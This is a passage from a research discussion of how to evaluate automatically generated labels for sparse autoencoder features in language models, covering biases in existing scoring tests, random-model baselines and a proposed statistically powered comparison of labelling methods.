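| F1 | 100% | 94% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 100% | 99% |

Correlation is reliable on an ordinary sample of inputs, but on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, the usual choice for simulation scoring, it favors labels that are too broad. Tests that generate new inputs from a label favor labels that are too narrow. If a feature responds to all cats and its label is "black cat", every generated picture will activate the feature, and the test won't show that the label leaves out other cats. A label is clearly better only if it does well on both kinds of test.

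*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a test aimed at broad labels. In one set of annotations, 101 different features had the label "plural nouns", so it could not be used to tell them apart. The test finds the features most often active on the same passages as the tested feature. A judge uses the label to rate one passage for the tested feature and one for a similar feature, and the score is the share of pairs in which the tested feature's passage gets the higher rating. This gives researchers a second way to choose near passages, separate from the one used for the prompt.

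### Does agreement with people settle it?

Fuzzing agrees fairly well with human ratings, but labels that are too broad probably score too well in those ratings. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, people rated how well a label fitted each of 700 passages, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a full description of the active words. They seem to have rated only passages on which the feature was active. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this kind of rating measures only recall, so "animal" would get full marks as a label for a neuron that responds to pets.

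In *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 24 AI experts read labels for 12 features of GPT-2. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss. Labels in a structured language, similar to a search pattern, did at least as well as ordinary labels on 9 of the 12 features. One ordinary label described "expected to" as a phrase that often indicates anticipation. A participant took this literally and wrote a near miss that used the phrase without conveying anticipation, but it still activated the feature strongly.

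This task is a good check on whether a label shows readers where a feature stops. But it would unfairly favor contrastive labels, because a phrase like "not past dates" tells the participant what to write as a near miss. A fairer test would have participants judge near misses written by someone who hadn't seen the label.

Other measures may not agree with one another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted simulation scoring to image autoencoders and checked the score in a user study. Standard measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, correlated neither with this score nor with each other. But the score uses five top-activating images and five random ones for each feature, so it probably penalises broad labels too little.

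### A benchmark with no judge

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, use contrast to score whole autoencoders without a model as judge. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of stories, five pairs for each of 1,000 subjects. The two stories in a pair share a subject but differ sharply in perspective or context. For each pair, Gulko and colleagues average every feature's activation over each story, which gives two lists of numbers, $V_1$ and $V_2$. They then calculate

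$$C = \max |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad I = \max |V_1 + V_2 - \bar{V}|$$

after putting the differences on a common scale. Here $\bar{V}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all the pairs. $C$ is high if some feature separates the two stories, and $I$ is high if some feature responds unusually strongly to the subject. The final score is $C + I - 0.25S$, where $S$ is the autoencoder's sparsity measure.

They compared this score with the interpretability scores of 48 autoencoders in SAEBench, a standard set of tests that does use a model as judge. The rank correlation was 0.55 for $C + I$ and 0.71 with the sparsity term added. They chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement with SAEBench, so the correlation may be lower for other autoencoders.

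CE-Bench could help a researcher choose an autoencoder with little computation. It can't compare ways of labelling, because it never uses a label. An autoencoder would get the same score whether its feature for "under someone's belt" was labelled with the whole idiom or just "belt".

### Do the scores beat random baselines?

A high label score doesn't show that a feature matters to the model if labels for partly random features score as well as those for trained features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points (a cosine of at least 0.8). GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to separate 50 passages where the feature was active from 50 random passages where it was silent. Accuracy averaged 0.88 for these autoencoders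 and 0.90 for an ordinary one.

The encoder could still learn which passages should activate these features, so they were not completely random. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.54 for an untrained autoencoder, compared with 0.74 for a trained one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on normal and randomised versions of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the two versions overlapped, while a control that replaced each input word with noise scored close to chance. The features of the randomised models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. A feature that responds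 only to "stop", for example, is easy to label correctly even if the model has learned nothing.

These results seriously undermine label scores as evidence that an autoencoder has found what the model computes. They matter less when comparing two labels for the same feature, since a label can correctly describe when a feature is active even if the feature is unimportant.

A useful control is to shuffle a feature's activations, so that the "active" and "silent" groups have no real difference, and ask for a label anyway. An explainer will nearly always find some difference, but the label should score no better than chance on new passages. If it scores higher, the test has a flaw. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found such a flaw in fuzzing. In the Gemma tests, wrongly marked passages averaged 19.9 marks and correctly marked ones averaged 9.2, so a rule that only counted marks scored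 0.98.

### A fair comparison

Seven conditions would separate the possible causes of an improvement:

| Condition | How the explainer gets to a label |
|---|---|
| Top-activation summary | It reads the strongest passages |
| Full-range summary | It reads passages from the whole activation range |
| Two-set prompt, random | It compares the full-range passages with random silent ones |
| Two-set prompt, near | It compares the full-range passages with near silent ones |
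| Triads alone | It compares the passages from the near prompt three at a time, and one more call merges the answers |
| Triads with a grid | It compares the same triads, and ratings decide which answer to keep |
| Two-set prompt with a grid | It answers the near prompt several times, and ratings decide which answer to keep |

Without the last condition, a researcher could not tell whether a grid needs triads or would work equally well with any list of candidate labels.

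Every condition should use the same features, explainer and token limit. For nine passages, triads with a grid take about twelve times as many input tokens as a single prompt. Conditions that need fewer tokens can use the remainder to generate extra labels from new samples of passages, plus a call to merge them. The request for the likeness and the difference should be worded the same way in the two-set prompts and the triads. All conditions should have the same maximum length for final labels and should equally allow them to include exclusions.

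*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* offers a good way to choose test passages. It takes the passages for writing labels and those for testing them from separate articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small both write labels, and each tests only the other's.

No single test is enough, because each has its own bias:

| Test | Fault it can reveal | Main bias |
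|---|---|---|
| Full-range active passages and random silent ones | A label that is wrong or too narrow | Hardly penalises broad labels |
| Full-range active passages and near silent ones, chosen by a new rule | A label that is too broad | Some silent passages may have the real property |
| New passages written from the label | A label that is wrong or too broad | Favours narrow labels |
| Text written with the feature amplified | A label that misses the effect on output | Favours labels based on output |
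| Near misses judged by people | A label that misleads its readers | Covers few features |

A feature that misses some of its own pattern will lower the score for generated passages, but it will do so in every condition.

All seven conditions use evidence about inputs, so there is little reason to expect them to differ much on the output test. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activations closely match their associated tokens are often poor at steering the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and a score for effects on output. The test is still worth running because a label that describes the inputs more precisely could be a worse guide to the output.

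### How many features would it take?

The answer depends mostly on how much the difference between two labels varies from feature to feature. The middle half of detection scores in the study by Paulo and colleagues ran from 0.63 to 0.85. If the scores are roughly normal, their standard deviation is 0.22 / 1.35, or 0.163. Two labels for the same feature should get similar scores, because some features are simply easier to describe. If the correlation between these scores is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the difference is

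$$s = 0.163\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

For $\rho = 0.75$, which is an assumption, $s$ is 0.115. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard formula for the number of items in a paired comparison. With an 80% chance of detecting a true gain $\delta$ and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0133}{0.02^2} \approx 260$$

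Detecting a gain of two points requires about 260 features, or about 520 if $\rho$ is only 0.5. Using different features in each condition would require more than 1,000 per condition, so it is much better to label the same features in every condition.

The design has four main comparisons, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among them raises the requirement to about 370 features for $\rho = 0.75$ and 740 for $\rho = 0.5$. A reasonable plan would be a pilot with perhaps 100 features to measure the real spread, followed by a study with 750. At the rate that Paulo and colleagues estimate for Llama 70B, scoring 5,250 labels on 300 passages each would cost less than $100.

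Existing comparisons are much smaller. Han and colleagues used the same examples, explainer and test sentences for both methods, but tested only ten features at each layer. With the same assumed spread, a test of ten features can reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more. Parkhamchuk and Payne's study used 27 features, enough to reliably detect gains of about 6 points or more.

Using more passages per feature doesn't make up for having too few features. A study with 750 features and 300 passages each has 225,000 answers per condition, but answers about the same feature tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error on one reading test look a third of its actual size. The safest approach is to calculate one score per feature and compare those scores.

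Repeated runs matter because labels for the same feature can score very differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) labelled one feature of Pythia-160M five times from different samples of text. All five labels were about formal or technical writing, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.71. Their detection scores varied less, from 0.50 to 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If that spread is typical, labelling each feature five times per condition would reduce the number of features needed from 260 to about 150. But it would take about 750 labels per condition instead of 260, so adding features gives a precise average with fewer labels.

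Five runs on 100 of the features would be enough to compare stability. Exact agreement is too strict a measure, since Boggust and colleagues found that two standard prompts gave identical labels only 0% and 12% of the time. A better measure is whether labels from different runs apply to the same passages.

The choice of features could easily hide a real benefit. If *DECODE* is right that fewer than one feature in ten has a visible pattern that its label misses, an average gain of two points would require a gain of more than 20 points on each of those features. Intruder detection needs no label, so it can remove features with no coherent pattern before the comparison starts. Selecting features because their current labels score badly would be a mistake, because some of those scores are low by chance and almost any new label would then look like an improvement.

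### Which result would credit what?

| Result on new near passages, with no loss on the other tests | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Both two-set prompts beat the full-range summary, and triads add nothing | Contrast |
| Only the near two-set prompt beats the full-range summary | Close contrasts |
| Triads alone beat the near two-set prompt | Triads |
| A grid improves triads and two-set prompts equally | The grid |
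| A grid improves triads more, and triads with a grid score highest | The combination |

If triads with a grid produced better labels than a top-activation summary, the comparison could not show which difference was responsible, because the two methods differ in the passages used, the question asked, the number of candidate labels and the way a label is chosen.

Even if triads alone produced better labels, the gain might come from splitting the work into many small prompts. Replacing each triad with a pair, one passage that activates the feature and one that doesn't, would show whether the third passage makes a difference.

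Each contrastive label should also be tested without its exclusions. If a shortened label such as "time limits for doing something" does as well as the full one, contrast helped the explainer identify what the activating passages have in common. If the advantage disappears, it came from the list of exclusions. If the list helps only on near passages chosen in the same way as those in the prompt, the label is mostly fitted to that way of choosing passages.

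A tie could also be informative. Boggust and colleagues tested whether their structured labels were better than ordinary ones, and also whether they were at most 5% worse. With several hundred features, a researcher could test whether one two-set prompt scores at most two points below triads with a grid. If it does, there would be little reason to pay for the extra calls.
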